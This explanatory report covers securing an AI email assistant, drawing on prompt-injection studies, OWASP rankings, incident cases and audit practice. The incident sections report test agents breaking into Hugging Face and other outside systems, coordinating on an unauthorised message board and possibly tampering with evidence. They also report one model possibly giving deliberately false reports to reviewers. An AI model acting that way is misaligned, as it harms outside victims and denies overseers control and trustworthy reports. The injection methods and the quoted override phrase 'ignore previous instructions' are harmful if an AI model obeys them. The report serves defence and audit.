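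The tip helped Anthropic start an internal review, and the project's reporting independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic removed the account and the organisation behind it, then built automated detections based on the operation's behaviour. Anthropic doesn't say how long the account had been active or how many innocent users the new detections flag.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed expert community in Israel. The community's website contained copied academic work and an index that made Russia look good.

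In October, OpenAI banned accounts behind a sham research centre aimed at Latin America. Its operators had used ChatGPT to write internal reports that mentioned the centre, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. They had also asked the model to find incidents they could falsely take credit for, and OpenAI couldn't confirm all their claims. Investigators who find an attacker's notes in a log should treat them as evidence of what the attacker wanted, and check separately what happened.

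Google's threat intelligence group based its September report on use of its own model, investigations by the security firm Mandiant and activity in criminal communities, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026). The November edition of the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that North Korean attackers had changed a settings file for Claude Code, a coding assistant, so that starting the program downloaded a backdoor, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. A company could catch such a change by regularly comparing the hash of each settings file with a trusted value.

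Many cases in these reports involve people misusing a model, which an application owner can do little about. Reports of attacks on other companies' AI applications are more useful to the company with the email assistant. In one of Anthropic's cases, a criminal injected instructions into an AI vendor's automated test environment, which made it output the credentials it held. The criminal then used similar techniques in a campaign against about thirty AI companies in about four days. A company that reads threat reports once a quarter would learn about such a campaign far too late.

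These reports cover only the misuse that somebody noticed. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many other accounts broke the same rules. If it doubled the next year, the cause could be more attackers, better detection or both. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also points out that attackers may use several models at different stages of an operation, so each developer may see only part of it.

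A company can roughly estimate how many attacks it missed by comparing the attacks found in two different ways. Suppose in one year alerts catch 20 attacks on the email assistant and employees report 10, with 5 on both lists. Employees reported a quarter of the attacks that alerts caught. If the two sources are independent, employees probably reported about a quarter of all attacks, which puts the total at about 40. The company found 25 different attacks, so it missed about 15. The number missed is higher if alerts and employees both tend to catch the most obvious attacks, and with counts this small the estimate is very uncertain.

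### Injections on public web pages

Two studies have searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for text meant to give instructions to AI systems. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, counted the injections they found. Google described the kinds it found and measured a trend, but didn't publish a count.

| | Khodayari and colleagues | Google |
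|---|---|---|
| Pages searched | 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 | Several monthly snapshots, each with 2–3 billion pages |
| First filter | 3,963 known phrases and variants | Common injection phrases |
| Further checks | Grouping of similar matches, then manual review | Classification by Gemini, then manual review |
| Result | 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, across 285 hosts | Malicious injections up 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 |

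The first study found injections on about one page in 124,000. Khodayari and colleagues rejected 57% of the phrase matches in Common Crawl because the same words appear in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Google also found that most matches in a simple search were harmless.

Both studies missed injections that didn't use familiar phrases. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found try to override the model's task directly. The figure is high partly because they searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They also counted every match in HTTP headers (the technical information a server sends with a page) as genuine. These matches made up about 45% of the Common Crawl total.

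Only a minority of the injections seem designed to cause serious harm. Khodayari and colleagues added results from two other search services, which brought their total to 15,387 injections. About 4,000 of these are meant to protect a site's content, about 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and about 1,500 to manipulate reputations. The most common template is an instruction for the model to return random numbers.

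Google likewise found mainly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI systems away. One page sent AI systems to another page that never finished loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, none very advanced. It also found some commands to delete a user's files, but thought they were unlikely to work. It doesn't say what share of the injections was malicious. It also gives no count, so the 32% rise could be from 25 to 33 cases or from 2,500 to 3,300.

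Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The email assistant's software strips the formatting from each email, so keeping some of the structure might help. However, these injections weren't written to defeat that defence, and the models had no "send" tool to misuse.

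Neither study shows how many hostile emails a company receives. Common Crawl has no private mail and leaves out most social media. A decoy mailbox would give the company a better idea of what attackers send it, but one mailbox might take months to collect enough cases to reveal a trend.

### From an outside report to a local test

An outside report helps the company only if someone checks whether the attack works on the company's own systems. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 70% of injections were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as metadata and code comments. Emails can contain the same kinds of hidden text. The company could turn this finding into a test of its email assistant in six steps, shown below with invented results.

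1. Collect. A named employee reads a short list of sources every week, including threat reports, research papers and notices from the model's developer. Warnings of attacks already spreading between companies go to the same person on the day they arrive. The employee records the source, the date, the claimed effect and whether anyone has reproduced it.

2. Judge relevance. The security team asks whether an attacker could get such text in front of the model and whether a tool could then do harm. Here the answer to both is yes. The catalogue already has white text on a white background, but not comments or text in a zero-size font. If the team rejects a report, it records why.

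3. Reproduce safely. The team uses a test mailbox with made-up invoices and a "send" tool that only records what it receives. The hidden instruction asks for an invoice to go to an address that the company owns. Before running the model, a tester looks at the extracted text. The software has removed the comments, so an instruction there can't reach the model, but it has kept the zero-size text. The tester runs the request 60 times with that text and 60 times without it. The assistant tries to send the invoice in four of the first 60 runs and none of the others.

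4. Search old traces. The company keeps email text for 30 days, and 9,000 stored emails contain hidden words. Nearly all are newsletters, which often hide a preview line for the inbox. The team narrows the search to cases where the assistant then wrote to an address that appeared only in hidden text. Two remain, and both are unsubscribe messages that employees had asked for. The team has found no past attack, but it can't check the text of emails older than 30 days.

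5. Add a detection rule. The developers change the software so that it drops any text an employee couldn't see. As a second defence, a new rule looks for outgoing messages to addresses that appear only in hidden text. The rule runs silently for a week to measure false alarms. After that, it holds such messages until the employee confirms the full address, so the unsubscribe messages can still go out. The attack and several variants go into the regression tests.

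6. Set an expiry date. The rule expires after 90 days unless its owner renews it. Before then, the owner counts its alarms and reruns the attack with the rule switched off. If dropping hidden text stops the attack every time and the rule has caught nothing else, the owner can remove the rule and keep the test.

Without expiry dates, old rules accumulate. If 50 rules each flag a different 0.02% of harmless requests, together they flag 1%. Some rules also stop working quickly. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents automatically rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. A rule that blocks one web address might therefore expire after 30 days, while code that limits who can receive mail should stay in place.

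## Incident records: what went wrong and how long it took to notice

Threat reports describe what attackers try, while incident records show which attacks and accidents did damage and how long it went unnoticed. The public records from 2025 and 2026 cover some kinds of failure far better than others. In the best-documented cases, the organisation responsible took from hours to months to notice.

### OWASP's incident data

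OWASP (2026) used incident data for the first time in its latest Top 10 for LLM Applications. According to ReversingLabs, a security vendor, the project's leaders collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. They built classifiers to sort the records by type of risk. The classifiers sorted 6,639 records (86%), and the rest had too little detail to classify.

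Hundreds of practitioners also voted on which risks matter most, as they had for earlier editions. OWASP weighted the vote at 75% and the incidents at 25%. Help Net Security reports that the project's leaders didn't want a single "noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners' judgement.

The table shows the result. Its notes draw partly on Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by another vendor.

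| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | First in the vote; outside the top ten on incidents alone |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Vote and incidents agree |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Vote and incidents agree |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Includes tampered or fake model files |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Now includes tampering during later training |
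| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Voters worried more about runaway costs |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Formerly system prompt leakage; now covers tool descriptions and other hidden text |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Concerns document indexes and memory |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Now includes programs that automatically load images or links from a model's answer |

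OWASP presumably combined something finer than positions, such as each risk's share of the votes, because a weighted average of positions doesn't explain this order. Under that average, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure would have scored about 2 if it came second on both counts, and would have taken first place.

Sorting errors could also change the counts for the less common risks. If the classifiers misfiled 2% of the records, about 133 would be under the wrong heading, which might be more than the total number of records for a rare risk.

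### Why prompt injection stayed first

Prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten if the ranking had been based on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that companies work hard to stop injections, so few successful ones reach a public database.

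This is plausible, but we can't test it with the incident data. A low count could also mean that attackers seldom try, or that victims don't notice attacks or don't report them. There are reasons to doubt that good defences are the main explanation. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues beat most of the published defences they tested. ReversingLabs reports that Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP project, says attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them.

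The choice of databases probably matters more. A vulnerability database lists flaws in products that other people use. It would include a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, but not a successful email attack on one company's in-house assistant. The company could handle that incident perfectly and leave no public record.

Classification may lower the count further, because one incident can fit several categories. If an injected email makes an agent forward private files, a classifier could reasonably put the case under prompt injection, excessive agency or sensitive information disclosure. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, also points out that the risks increasingly overlap.

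The number of recorded incidents is roughly

recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share noticed × share made public.

An incident database can make one risk look much more common than another even when both do harm equally often, because people notice and publish some kinds of incidents more than others. Suppose attackers try 100,000 injections and 1% succeed, doing harm 1,000 times. If victims notice 10% of the successes and publish 5% of those they notice, the database gains five incidents. Suppose wrong answers also do harm 1,000 times, but people notice 80% of those cases and publish 10% of the ones they notice. The database then gains 80 incidents, 16 times as many as for injections.

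This could partly explain why misinformation ranks so high on incidents. People can see a false answer on their screens, while many injections are designed to go unseen. Misinformation still deserves attention in agents, because a wrong answer can lead directly to a wrong action. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent critical flaw and wastes three hours of an engineer's time.

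### Why excessive agency rose to third

OWASP has a stronger case for moving excessive agency from sixth to third, because both the vote and the incidents support the move. Companies have also changed what they build. Jeremy London of the security company Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat programs when OWASP started the list, but that agents with tools, memory and file access had become normal by 2026.

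The agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements, since the voters had probably read about many of the same incidents. An agent that deletes files is also easy to notice. More agents in use will produce more incidents even if each agent is as safe as before. If incidents triple while the number of agents quadruples, the risk per agent falls by a quarter. OWASP's data doesn't include the number of agents, so it can't be used to calculate this risk.

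People who promote the list may also have something to sell. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, notes that Wilson is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. Wilson's advice to limit an agent's tools and permissions is still sound, because it follows from how agents work.

A company shouldn't work through the risks in ranked order. Improper output handling came last, but it includes the image trick that can carry stolen text out of the email assistant. OWASP also says the list covers models used as components and refers companies with agents to its separate agentic list, so a company that runs the email assistant needs both lists.

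### Cases at application owners and suppliers

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an outsider extract data with one email, but researchers seem to have found it before attackers did. The security company Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and the flaw became public in June. Microsoft said no customers were affected.

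Microsoft's customers didn't have to install anything, but they couldn't repair the flaw themselves. For about four months, only people at Microsoft and Aim knew about it. A customer could have reduced the risk only with a general precaution, such as keeping outside email away from an assistant that can also read confidential documents.

The second case began in a supplier's code, the editor extension for Amazon's AI coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. On 13 July 2025, an attacker changed the extension's public code, adding instructions for the assistant to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon released the tampered version on 17 July. Outside researchers alerted the company on 23 July, six days after the release. Amazon published a notice that day and a clean version on 24 July.

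Amazon said an error in the attacker's code had stopped the instructions from running. It traced the change to an access token with more rights than it needed, replaced the credentials and removed the code. Because the attacker's mistake prevented the damage, this case provides little evidence of whether Amazon's defences would have stopped a working version.

The maker of Cline, another coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort bug reports from the public. On 1 January 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan warned the company that a hostile bug report could manipulate the agent and expose the credentials for publishing Cline's software. He got no answer and went public on 9 February, 39 days later. The company then removed the agent within hours but, by its own account, revoked the wrong credential.

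On 17 February, someone used a stolen credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it about eight hours later. Cline then revoked the right credential and changed how it publishes releases. It noticed the bad release fairly quickly, but it had more than six weeks after Khan's report to prevent one.

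### Cases in developers' own test systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets that other companies download. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking cybersecurity tests with some safeguards reduced. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

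| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour that led to the attack emerges in OpenAI's research systems |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| By 15 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it without knowing who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents probably did it |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |

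Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says it detected the intrusion "earlier this week", largely with its own AI. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. When Hugging Face published the notice, it had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still working out whether customers' data was affected.

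*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the attack on Hugging Face from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. OpenAI found out that it was behind the attack when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

OpenAI missed and failed to act on several earlier warnings that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the attack.

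Outside investigators could check only part of this history. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to examine the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July only. Their 91-page analysis concentrates on a message board that the agents used without permission. METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check what the models had done inside the two companies' networks (OpenAI, 2026).

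OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models did things they weren't meant to do) as of security. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more emphasis on gaps in monitoring and governance. Both descriptions fit the facts but lead to different fixes. A company that rents its model can't retrain it, so it can learn more from the gaps in monitoring.

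OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists planned changes to network protection, security testing, alerts, incident response and monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It also claims that the guardrails in OpenAI's live products would have identified the incident as unsafe. This is plausible for an attack this large, but showing that a detector recognises a known attack is easier than showing that it would have raised a usable alarm at the time, among all the false ones.

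OpenAI took much longer to notice another case, in which its agents accessed a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June. It learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Later that month it paused training of its most capable models, though it named a separate incident as the trigger.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests that went back to April. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. By the end of August, Anthropic had halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

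These developers give their models harder tasks and more freedom than an ordinary company would, but any red team can cause an incident if its test copy is connected to real systems. A tester who forgets to replace the email assistant's "send" tool with one that only records messages could send real invoices to a stranger.

### How long it took to notice

Time to detect is the time from the start of an attack or failure until the organisation responsible discovered it. For each case, the last column lists a record that could have shortened that time, although the companies may already have kept some of these records without checking them.

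| Case | Start | Discovery | Time to detect | Record that could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | No known attack | January 2025, through outside researchers | Nothing to measure | Web addresses in answers that contain text from private mail or files |
| Amazon Q Developer | 13 July 2025 | 23 July, through outside researchers | 10 days | Code changes with no matching approval |
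| Cline | 17 February 2026 | Same day | At most about eight hours | New versions with no matching entry in Cline's release log |
| Hugging Face, as victim | 11 July 2026 | By 15 July | At most four days | Credentials used from unfamiliar machines |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | Nine days | Outgoing traffic from test machines that should have none |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | 44 to 74 days | Outside addresses that agents contacted, compared with an approved list |
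| Anthropic's tests | April 2026 | By 30 July | At most four months | Connections to machines outside the list of practice targets |

Detection times depend heavily on which event they are counted from. OpenAI took between 70 and 80 days instead of nine if the count starts when the behaviour emerged in May. Amazon took six days instead of ten if the count starts at the release of the tampered version. A company that tracks its own detection times should record which event it counts from.

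Most of the useful records are lists of permitted connections, approved code changes or genuine releases. A program can compare these lists with what happened without judging whether a text looks hostile. For the email assistant, the closest equivalent is a daily check of every address it wrote to against the addresses that employees had confirmed.

Records help only if somebody reads the alerts. OpenAI had warnings weeks before the attack, and Cline had a written report that described the danger. Each kind of alert needs a named person and a deadline for a first response. The address where outsiders report flaws needs both too, because outsiders were the first to warn of the problem in several of these cases.

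The longer delays also suggest that 30 days is too short to keep email text, since the Medicare access went unnoticed for at least 44 days. The company with the email assistant could keep 90 days of text for requests in which the assistant read outside material and then sent something out.

The cases are relevant to a dispute about OWASP's advice to build the surrounding system so that a fooled model can't do serious harm. Larry Maccherone, a software company founder quoted by ReversingLabs, fears that companies will respond by adding more and more approval steps. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it varies a little every time. He thinks companies should concentrate on noticing failures quickly and learning from them.

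He is right that quick feedback was missing. But Hugging Face noticed within four days, and by then the agents already had its data. A company can limit what an agent's tools will do without predicting the agent's behaviour. It needs such limits to prevent harm it can't undo, and quick feedback for everything else.

### Attacks that never reach the record

Public incident records leave out the attacks that pipelines stop, so they can't be used to work out how often pipelines succeed. If the email assistant's defences stop 500 hostile emails in a year and the 501st gets through, the company appears in the record once. A company with no defences that received a single hostile email and lost its invoices would also appear once.

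Incident records also omit attacks that nobody notices, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose attackers hijack the assistant 20 times in a year, and the company discovers 12 of the attacks after a median of six days. The median for all 20 lies between the tenth and eleventh fastest discoveries, close to the slowest of the 12, which might have taken two months.

Secrecy also biases the sample of known incidents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases involved outside victims and received wide attention. A company whose assistant leaks a salary list to an employee has less reason to tell the public and may not be required to.

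The company can get better figures by running test attacks on itself. The red team sends ten harmless attacks at random times over three months and tells only one manager outside the security team. Because the red team knows when each attack started, it can measure how long detection took and count the attacks that nobody noticed. Ten attacks are too few for a precise detection rate, so the company should combine the results over several years. It should also count real attacks that its defences blocked, since these never become incidents.

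### What to do after an incident

A company needs a response plan before its first incident. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security staff in general, including those who know little about generative AI. Much of the response is the same as for any security breach, but language models complicate some of it.

In the earlier example, a hidden line in email C made the assistant send eleven invoices to a stranger. Once the mail administrator reports this, the company could proceed as follows.

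1. Contain the damage. The person on duty switches off the "send" tool for everyone and leaves the search working. The switch has to be in the company's software, because a new line in the system prompt telling the model not to send mail could fail just as the old instructions did. The team also blocks the assistant from reading email C, including any copy in the document index, cached results or saved notes. Otherwise the next request could start the attack again. If nobody yet knows which tools the attacker used, it is safer to switch off the whole assistant.

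2. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy email C with its hidden text before anyone deletes it, and stop the automatic deletion of related traces. They also save the system prompt, the permissions and the model's version. The supplier may replace the model at any time, so the team should try to reproduce the attack that day if it can. It does this in a test mailbox with the "send" tool disconnected.

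3. Revoke access. The team replaces the logins and keys that the assistant used, and any passwords that appeared in the stolen messages. It then tries the old credentials to confirm that they no longer work. That check takes a minute and would have shown Cline that it had revoked the wrong one.

4. Repair the weakness. A filter for email C's wording is a useful stopgap. The underlying faults are that the assistant could write to an unknown address and that an employee approved the message in two seconds without reading it. The developers make the "send" tool refuse unconfirmed addresses and put the full address and attachments on the approval screen.

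5. Retest. Suppose the attack worked in nine of 60 runs before the repair, or 15%. If the repair had no effect, 19 further runs would have a 95% chance of exposing this. The team also tests the address rule with a forged command, tries variants of the attack and confirms that ordinary replies still go out. Only then does it switch the "send" tool back on.

6. Notify the people affected. Legal staff decide whom the company must tell and by when. The customers named in the invoices need to know, because a criminal could use the details to send them convincing false bills. So does the supplier whose address email C came from, since an attacker may control that mailbox. The model's developer may be able to warn other customers.

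The steps overlap in practice. Preserving evidence shouldn't delay containment, and notification shouldn't wait for a complete explanation. Hugging Face published a notice saying it was still checking whether customers' data was affected. OpenAI told the government about the Medicare access between 10 and 40 days after learning of it. Until then, the portal's operators couldn't begin their own search for damage.

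The company should decide in advance who may switch off the assistant at night without asking a manager, and how employees will send urgent mail while it is off, because these decisions are hard to make during an incident. A rehearsal will show whether the switch works and how long it takes. If switching off the "send" tool takes two hours because only one developer knows how, and the assistant sends 100 messages an hour, the attacker has another 200 chances.

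## Who checks the pipeline: internal audit, outside review and law

An emergency switch helps only if somebody rehearses using it, and the same is true of release tests, alerts and repairs. The teams that run these controls have little reason to report that they have neglected them, so the pipeline ends with an audit by people outside those teams.

A tester checks whether a hostile email can get invoices out of the assistant, while an auditor checks whether anyone ran that test on the version now in use and what happened if the assistant failed. The two can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose the assistant resists every attack this month because its rented model happens to be strong, but the team stopped testing in January. The auditor should fail that pipeline, because nobody would notice if the supplier's next update made the assistant weaker. If a team finds a serious flaw and holds back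 the release, its pipeline is working even though the assistant is flawed.

### The three-lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors publishes a model of who should check whom. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) describes it for people who work on AI. The table applies the model to the company with the email assistant.

| Line | Job | At the company |
|---|---|---|
| First | Build and run the controls | The product team, the red team and the staff who watch the alerts |
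| Second | Oversee risk and challenge the first line | A risk manager who sets the release rules and reviews exceptions |
| Third | Check the other two independently | An internal auditor |

The first two lines are part of management, and the third, internal audit, reports to the board. The board delegates the work to managers but oversees the auditors directly, so it doesn't have to rely on managers' accounts of their own performance. Outside auditors can also report to the board.

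A red team's attacks are one of the pipeline's controls, so the team is not an independent check on the pipeline, even though it attacks other people's work. Someone else has to check whether it tests often enough and whether anyone acts on the results.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that companies training the most capable models need a third line, partly because dangerous abilities can arise in a model without anyone noticing. He also warns that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefit depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. For example, an auditor who has only checked financial accounts might accept a screenshot of a passed test without asking which model version it covered.

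### The audit framework of Raji and colleagues

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) presents a widely cited framework for in-house AI audits. The team, most of whom worked at Google, borrowed methods from aviation, medical devices and finance to help companies check a product against their own ethical principles before launch. A security auditor can replace the principles with rules such as "the assistant sends mail only to addresses that the employee has confirmed".

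| Stage | What auditors do in the framework | Equivalent for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Confirm the product's purpose and the standard it must meet; assess who could be harmed | Agree the security rules and the worst acceptable outcome |
| Mapping | Interview staff, record who built what, and begin a list of foreseeable failures | Trace how an outsider's text reaches the model and who owns each control |
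| Artifact collection | Check that the required documents exist | Collect the threat model, test results, permissions and incident reports |
| Testing | Try to make the product fail, starting with the failures that matter most | Send hostile emails and forged tool calls |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the standard, agree repairs and write the report | Decide whether the assistant may stay in use, and under what limits |

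The list of foreseeable failures is a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard tool in safety engineering. Auditors begin it during mapping, use it to choose tests, and revise it after seeing the results. At the end, they collect all the documents in a design history file, an idea from medical-device makers, so that a later reader can reconstruct the main decisions.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One wants a smile detector for photo booths. The auditors find that people over 45 make up only about a fifth of the faces in its training data, and the team could retrain the model on a wider range of faces before launch. The other client wants software to screen reports of child abuse. The audit might end that project, because a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child in danger. These examples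 show how an audit could work, but they aren't evidence that companies using the framework find more faults.

The framework needs some changes before a company can use it for security. It concentrates on the period before launch, but new attacks on the email assistant can appear at any time. It also has auditors draw up the repair plan with the engineers, and they may write missing documents themselves. An auditor who does either will be checking their own work the following year. It would be safer for the auditor to record the missing document as a failure and leave the product team to write it.

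Raji and colleagues call auditing "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and acknowledge that AI developers work faster and document less than aircraft makers. A company that changes its assistant every week can't repeat all five stages for every change, but it can go through them once for each new application and then audit the process for testing later changes.

### An audit of the email assistant's pipeline

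An auditor could begin with the five checks below.

| Check | Evidence needed | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Did tests run and block bad releases? | Ten releases from the deployment system, with test results, dates, versions and any written exceptions | A release without the required tests, or one that went out after failing them without a named person accepting the risk |
| Does an attack raise an alert? | The time a planted email arrived, the time of the alert and the time a person opened it | No alert, or no response by the deadline in the response plan |
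| Did old findings lead to repairs? | Catalogue entries, the matching code changes and the results of the retests | A finding without an owner, or one marked as closed without a retest |
| Is the inventory complete? | Suppliers' bills, network records and software contracts | An unlisted application that handles real data or outside text |
| Who can switch monitoring off? | Every account with that right, and a trial on a test copy | One person can do it alone, or nobody receives a warning |

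The auditor should take the list of releases from the system that deploys new versions. A list from the test records would leave out the releases that nobody tested. Suppose the company changed the assistant 40 times last year and skipped the tests on eight changes. A random sample of ten changes has a 92% chance of including at least one of the eight. If it skipped the tests on only two, the chance falls to 44%. The auditor should therefore add the riskiest changes to the sample, such as a new model or a new tool.

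If all ten releases passed their tests, the records can't show whether a failed test would have stopped a release. To find out, the auditor can submit a version with a known fault, such as a "send" tool that accepts any address, to a copy of the release system that isn't connected to live use. If that version gets through, the release check isn't working.

For the second check, the auditor sends an unannounced test attack, like those the red team uses to measure detection times. If the model follows the attack's hidden instruction in only 15% of runs, the lack of a tool-call alarm may just mean that the model did not make a bad call. The auditor should therefore pick an email that the text detector has always flagged in tests, and separately send a forged "send" command to test the tool-call check. One trial in office hours and another on a Sunday night would show whether the response depends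 on who is at work.

To check old findings, the auditor picks some closed entries in the attack catalogue, finds the repair for each and reruns the attack. The auditor also picks some problems recorded elsewhere, such as in emails to the address for reporting flaws, and looks for them in the catalogue. Both checks are needed because starting only from the catalogue would miss reports that nobody entered. It would have missed the written warning that Cline's maker left unanswered for 39 days.

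Suppose the company's inventory lists 14 applications, but network records show 17 programs contacting model suppliers. One of the extra three is a retired test copy that still runs, one is a coding tool, and the third is a script that sends job applications to a model for summaries. The script fails the check immediately because it handles strangers' text and personal data. AI features inside purchased software may not appear in these records, so the auditor also needs the contracts.

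The last check covers who can switch off the logs, and who can get much the same effect by raising a detector's threshold to 1, shortening the time that traces are kept or redirecting alerts to an unread mailbox. The auditor compares the accounts that have these rights with the current staff list, then switches logging off in a test copy to see whether anyone notices.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats audit frequency as a trade-off between keeping audits current and avoiding too much friction for staff. The company could run an automated comparison of inventory and traffic every month, and do all five checks once a year and after any serious incident.

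### The case for and against in-house auditors

Access is the best argument for auditing in-house. Raji and colleagues point out that outsiders often see only a model's outputs, while an employee can read internal documents, interview developers and examine a product before release. An in-house auditor can start on the day a problem appears, without negotiating a contract. The auditor may also know that the team always rushes releases at the end of a quarter, and take samples from those weeks.

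The main problem is that this same closeness gives in-house auditors a shared interest with the people they audit. Raji and colleagues warn that internal audits can turn into reputation management. An auditor whose pay and promotion depend on the head of engineering may describe a missing test as a documentation issue.

Reporting to the board helps with this, provided the board also decides the auditor's pay and dismissal. It helps less if directors are as keen as managers to launch the product. The company can also rotate auditors every few years so they don't become too friendly with one team, though each new auditor will need time to learn the system.

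Neither measure does much about shared blind spots. If nobody at the company has thought of attachments as a way to attack the system, the threat model omits them and the red team doesn't test them. An auditor who works from that threat model would confirm that every listed test took place, and the clean result would be accurate but misleading. An outside assessor could write a separate threat model without seeing the company's, and the differences between the two would show where to look. A small company with no auditor of its own could do this too, perhaps by exchanging staff for a week with a non-competing firm.

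### Outside reviewers at OpenAI

Outside reviewers can also lack independence, as the review of the Hugging Face incident shows. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually open about its terms. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to the conclusions other than those noted in the report.

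The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs. The table compares that access with what the reviewers had.

| Access needed | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | Not for the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering a little over 90% of the agents' message-board activity |
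| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; how the behaviour arose in training was outside the agreed scope |

The reviewers at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they took the word "PHASEONE" to mean a stage of a project. On their third visit OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196, and they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the other agents' work. The company's auditor should therefore choose the sample instead of accepting one from the team under audit.

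The reviewers also checked whether their records were complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The company's auditor could check a sample of billed requests against the traces in the same way.

Agents could have altered some of the evidence. OpenAI reported that they had gained administrator rights over the system holding the message board by 19 July, a day before staff copied the board's contents. METR thinks tampering is unlikely to have changed the records materially but can't rule it out. The company's auditor should therefore include the assistant's own login when listing the accounts that can switch off monitoring.

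The reviewers had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5% of the attacking agents ran on. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that some of its reports were deliberately false. An auditor who uses a language model to read traces should choose a different model from the one the audited assistant runs on, and check a sample by hand.

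METR also says that its staff knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting. It stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. They wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US board that investigates plane crashes, if necessary by law. A legal right of entry would deal with the incentive problem, because investigators would no longer depend on developers to invite them back.

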